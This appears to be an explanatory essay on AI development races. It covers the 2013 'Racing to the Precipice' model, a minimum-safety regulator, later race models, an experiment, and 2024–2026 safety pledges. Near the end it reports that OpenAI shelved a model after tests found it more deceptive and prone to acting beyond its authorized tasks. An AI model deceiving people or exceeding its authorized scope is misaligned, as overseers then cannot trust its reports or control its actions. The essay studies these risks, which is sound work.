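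Yudkowsky and colleagues also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight, and that hardware might be plentiful by the time someone solved it. If so, inspectors would have little to check besides people's ideas. MIRI's proposed treaty on chips relies on the opposite assumption.

Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, collected several reasons for pessimism. When the philosopher David Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US military wouldn't try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. The arms control scholar Ted Greenwood concluded in 1986 that no treaty had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and could have developed at the time. But Tomasik also noted that countries had agreed to ban biological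 weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.

Recent research on treaties doesn't settle the matter. Perry World House's collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and concluded that an AI treaty would probably need a hybrid of existing inspection systems. Large-scale inspection is at least possible, since the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

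### Capability, safety and enmity

The model promised in the 2011 abstract appeared two years later. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined a number of teams, n, competing to build the first AI. They defined three quantities:

- *Capability*, c, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
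- *Safety level*, s, is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- *Enmity*, e, is how much each team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e.

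The maximum ability, μ, determines how much teams gain by skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions adds only 1 to its score, while differences in ability can be as large as 10. If μ is 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions can overtake any rival that keeps all of its own.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, sets of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. They considered three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, not even its own; each team knows only its own (private information); or every team knows every team's capability (public information).

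### A race between two teams

The case with public information needs only a little algebra. Suppose that the leader's capability exceeds the rival's by d and that the leader chooses safety level s. The rival can win only by choosing a safety level below s − d. It has two options:

- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the rival.
- If it undercuts the leader by as little as possible, it wins with a safety level just under s − d, which is worth about s − d.

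The rival stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d. This simplifies to s ≤ d/e, so the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of up to d/e, or up to 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

For example, suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5:

| Leader's safety level | Value to the rival of staying behind | Value to the rival of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
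| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

At 0.5 the rival would undercut the leader, so the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity is 1, the leader has to go down to 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.2, the leader can take every precaution, and the risk is zero.

Neither team is foolish or misinformed. The leader would prefer to be careful, but it will lose if it is more careful than its lead allows.

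In a two-team race, a leader that cared only about preventing a disaster could greatly reduce the risk by letting its rival win. If the leader kept its safety level at 1 whatever its rival did, the rival could win with a level just under 0.8, and the risk would be about 20 percent instead of 80. If the leader quit, the rival would have nobody left to race and could take every precaution.

With a third team, the leader's withdrawal no longer reliably reduces the risk. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader, still 0.2 ahead, quits. If the second team is only 0.05 ahead of the third, its safety level will be just 0.05, and the risk rises from 80 to 95 percent. If it is 0.4 ahead, the risk falls to 60 percent. Under the model's assumptions, these effects cancel out exactly on average in a race of three or more teams, because the gap between second and third place follows the same probability distribution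 as the gap between first and second. A leader that quits for moral reasons therefore changes who wins but not the average risk. The runner-up would help more by quitting, since that would lengthen the leader's lead.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

When no team knows anything about capabilities, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so safety falls as enmity or the number of teams increases.

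The formulas for all three conditions give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Most people would expect the effects of enmity and of the number of teams. The effect of information is more surprising. Armstrong and colleagues highlighted in their abstract that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

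"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) says in its abstract that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. That is too strong, as the paper later acknowledges. The model is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, are both low. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and a μ of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 72 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 35 percent if they also know each other's. Extra teams can also reduce the risk under private information. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

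Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams, sharing technology, merging projects, and choosing lines of research in which cutting corners gains little. They were less sure how to handle information, since secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. AI companies now publish test scores for most of their models, so each has a fairly good idea of how capable the others' models are, except for the stronger ones kept for internal use.

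The model leaves out a risk of mergers. One reader in the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* concluded that people should hope for a monopoly on AI, but Shulman and Armstrong had warned in 2011 that a country with a monopoly might use it to establish permanent totalitarian rule.

### A minimum level of safety

The 2013 model has no regulator, though a commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested adding one. A simple regulator is easy to add to the two-team race.

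Suppose inspectors make sure that no team's safety level falls below m. The rival can no longer undercut a leader whose safety level is m + d or less, because it would have to go below m to do so. The leader can therefore choose whichever is higher, d/e or m + d, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the risks of disaster are:

| Enforced minimum | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
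| None | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A minimum of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.7, because the leader can use its whole lead for extra precautions. A low minimum may have no effect. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader already has a safety level of 0.4 without any rule, and a minimum of 0.1 would secure a level of only 0.3.

If the minimum safety level of 0.5 is only a promise and enmity is 0.5, the rival has a reason to cheat. When the leader keeps its promise by choosing exactly 0.5, the rival gets 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.30 by secretly cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3. The rival therefore cheats and wins, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent, compared with 60 percent in a race without any promise. A leader that expects this will drop to 0.4, the level it would choose if there were no promise.

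Inspections that catch half of all cheating don't deter it if the only penalty is disqualification. The rival still gets about 0.275 on average by cheating, compared with 0.25 by staying honest. An additional penalty worth a little over 0.05 would be enough to deter it. If enmity were 1, the additional penalty would have to be worth more than 0.3, nearly a third of the value of winning safely. Bitter rivals therefore need a much tougher agreement than friendly ones, and they are less likely to sign it.

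A strict rule that covers the leader but not the rival has the same effect as a promise that only the leader keeps. The rival wins with a safety level just under 0.3, and the risk is 70 percent. That is worse than no rule if enmity is 0.5, but better if enmity is 1, when the risk without a rule is 80 percent. This is the main difficulty with national laws. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they find lagging behind a rival unacceptable.

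### What the model leaves out

The model is useful for showing which changes would raise or lower the risk, though even this depends on some strong simplifications. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or put capability and safety on the same scale.

In the model, the race has a single finish line, and a company that finishes second can never catch up. A reader in the LessWrong thread objected that developers will probably build many intermediate AIs on the way to superintelligence, and that each will be worth having. A company could then fall behind and catch up later.

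Each team also chooses its safety level once. Another reader thought a company might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe that their current work could threaten humanity's survival. This reader therefore doubted that it is dangerous for teams to learn about their own progress.

The model's most serious omission is the possibility of error, since every team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is. A team that thinks its AI is 90 percent safe when it is really 30 percent safe may cause a disaster without deciding to cut corners, and low enmity between teams won't prevent that. Shulman and Armstrong had raised the problem of overoptimistic competitors in 2011, but the model leaves it out.

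Later researchers dropped some of these simplifications. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race with many rounds. Teams decide in each round whether to follow safety precautions, and the chance of a disaster grows with the number of times the winner skipped them. *To regulate or not* (2019), which analyzes a similar race, adds a chance that somebody discovers unsafe work. It finds that regulation is needed in more situations as the number of teams grows, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that always ignores safety and wins.

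*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds directly on the 2013 model. A windfall clause is a company's promise to share its profits if they become extraordinarily large. A believable promise would lower enmity in the model by making losing less painful. In the two-team example, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 80 to 60 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) also tested a race on real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

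Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if they were behind or if their opponent had just chosen it.

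This supports the idea that much of the pressure comes from the runner-up. However, players who were ahead tended to relax, whereas a leader in the 2013 model has to cut corners too. The result is also tentative, because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis that produced it. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment couldn't show how people behave when an accident would harm everyone.

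### Joint promises since 2024

AI companies have made several joint promises that might, in principle, set a minimum level of safety. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Each framework would define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

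That was an unusually strong promise, but each company chose its own limit and could revise it. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to publicly disclose any such adjustment. The clause is understandable, and the model predicts it, since a company's safety level depends on how few precautions its rivals can take without consequences.

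The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which a later White House statement lists as SpaceX) agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The original text gave no dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They must have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting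 by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

On November 9, after the accord was signed but before its deadlines were set, another group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

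| | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 16 companies at first | Six American companies | Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
| Who did not | Most governments left it to the companies | Microsoft and all Chinese developers | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
| Common limit on risk | None; each company set its own | None so far, though the companies will meet to set standards | None |
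| Deadlines | February 2025 for the frameworks | December 2026 and January 2027 | None |

None of the three sets an enforced minimum. The accord comes closest to providing inspections, because an auditor could find out whether a company is as careful as it claims. Reliable knowledge of how careful a rival is could give both teams the confidence to slow down, whereas the information that worries Armstrong and colleagues, how capable a rival is, can make a team cut corners. But the accord doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

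Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applied a newer race model to the accord. Three companies divide their computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. The race runs from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumed that at full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, figures he took from a published scenario, not from data. The model gives these results:

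| What the companies do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All race, with 5 percent of computing power on safety | 75% |
| All race, with 25 percent on safety | 54% |
| One slows to the pace that would be best for all three together | 57% |
| All slow down, with a delay of at most 12 months | 47% |
| All slow to the pace that would be best for all three together | 6% |

Audits could help in this model if they led companies to spend more on safety. But the companies would then also race harder, raising the share of computing power they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent, which would cancel part of the benefit. The accord puts no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race.

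The last row assumes an extreme rule, so it is a weaker argument for a common rule than it looks. Each company would spend only 0.06 percent of its computing power on making AI more capable, and the 18 months would become 69. This is close to a ban, and companies that agreed on it among themselves might break competition law. The fourth row is a more realistic guide to what a negotiated slowdown could achieve, and the chance of catastrophe in that row is still nearly even under Gan's pessimistic starting assumption.

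Gan also finds that companies would slow down just as much if they all published every advance in capability immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. This doesn't contradict the 2013 result about information, because learning that a rival is ahead is different from receiving the rival's technology. In practice, though, companies publish late and keep some of their work private, and foreign competitors could also read anything they published.

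### OpenAI holds back a model

On September 28, 2026, the day before the accord, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

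This seems to contradict the 2013 race model, in which a company with a small lead should cut corners. OpenAI has several close competitors, so its lead is small, but it gave up a planned release after its AI model failed a standard that no law or joint agreement had set.

One explanation is that OpenAI wasn't near a finish line. It could miss a month and recover because customers who try a competitor's model can come back, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A deceptive model would also have hurt OpenAI through lost customers, lawsuits and attention from regulators. In the 2013 model, a careless team suffers only if there is a disaster that harms everyone. Ordinary business risks can therefore give a company a reason to be careful that the 2013 model doesn't include, at least when customers can notice the problem.

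The decision is better evidence for the LessWrong reader who expected safety efforts to change during a race, because OpenAI acted on a bad result from its test. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

But a company can shelve a release and still be in the race. Armstrong and colleagues were concerned about who builds a decisive AI first, and OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to sell the model. A harder test would come if a company believed that its next model could put it permanently ahead, that a rival was a few weeks behind, and that the model might not be safe even to train.
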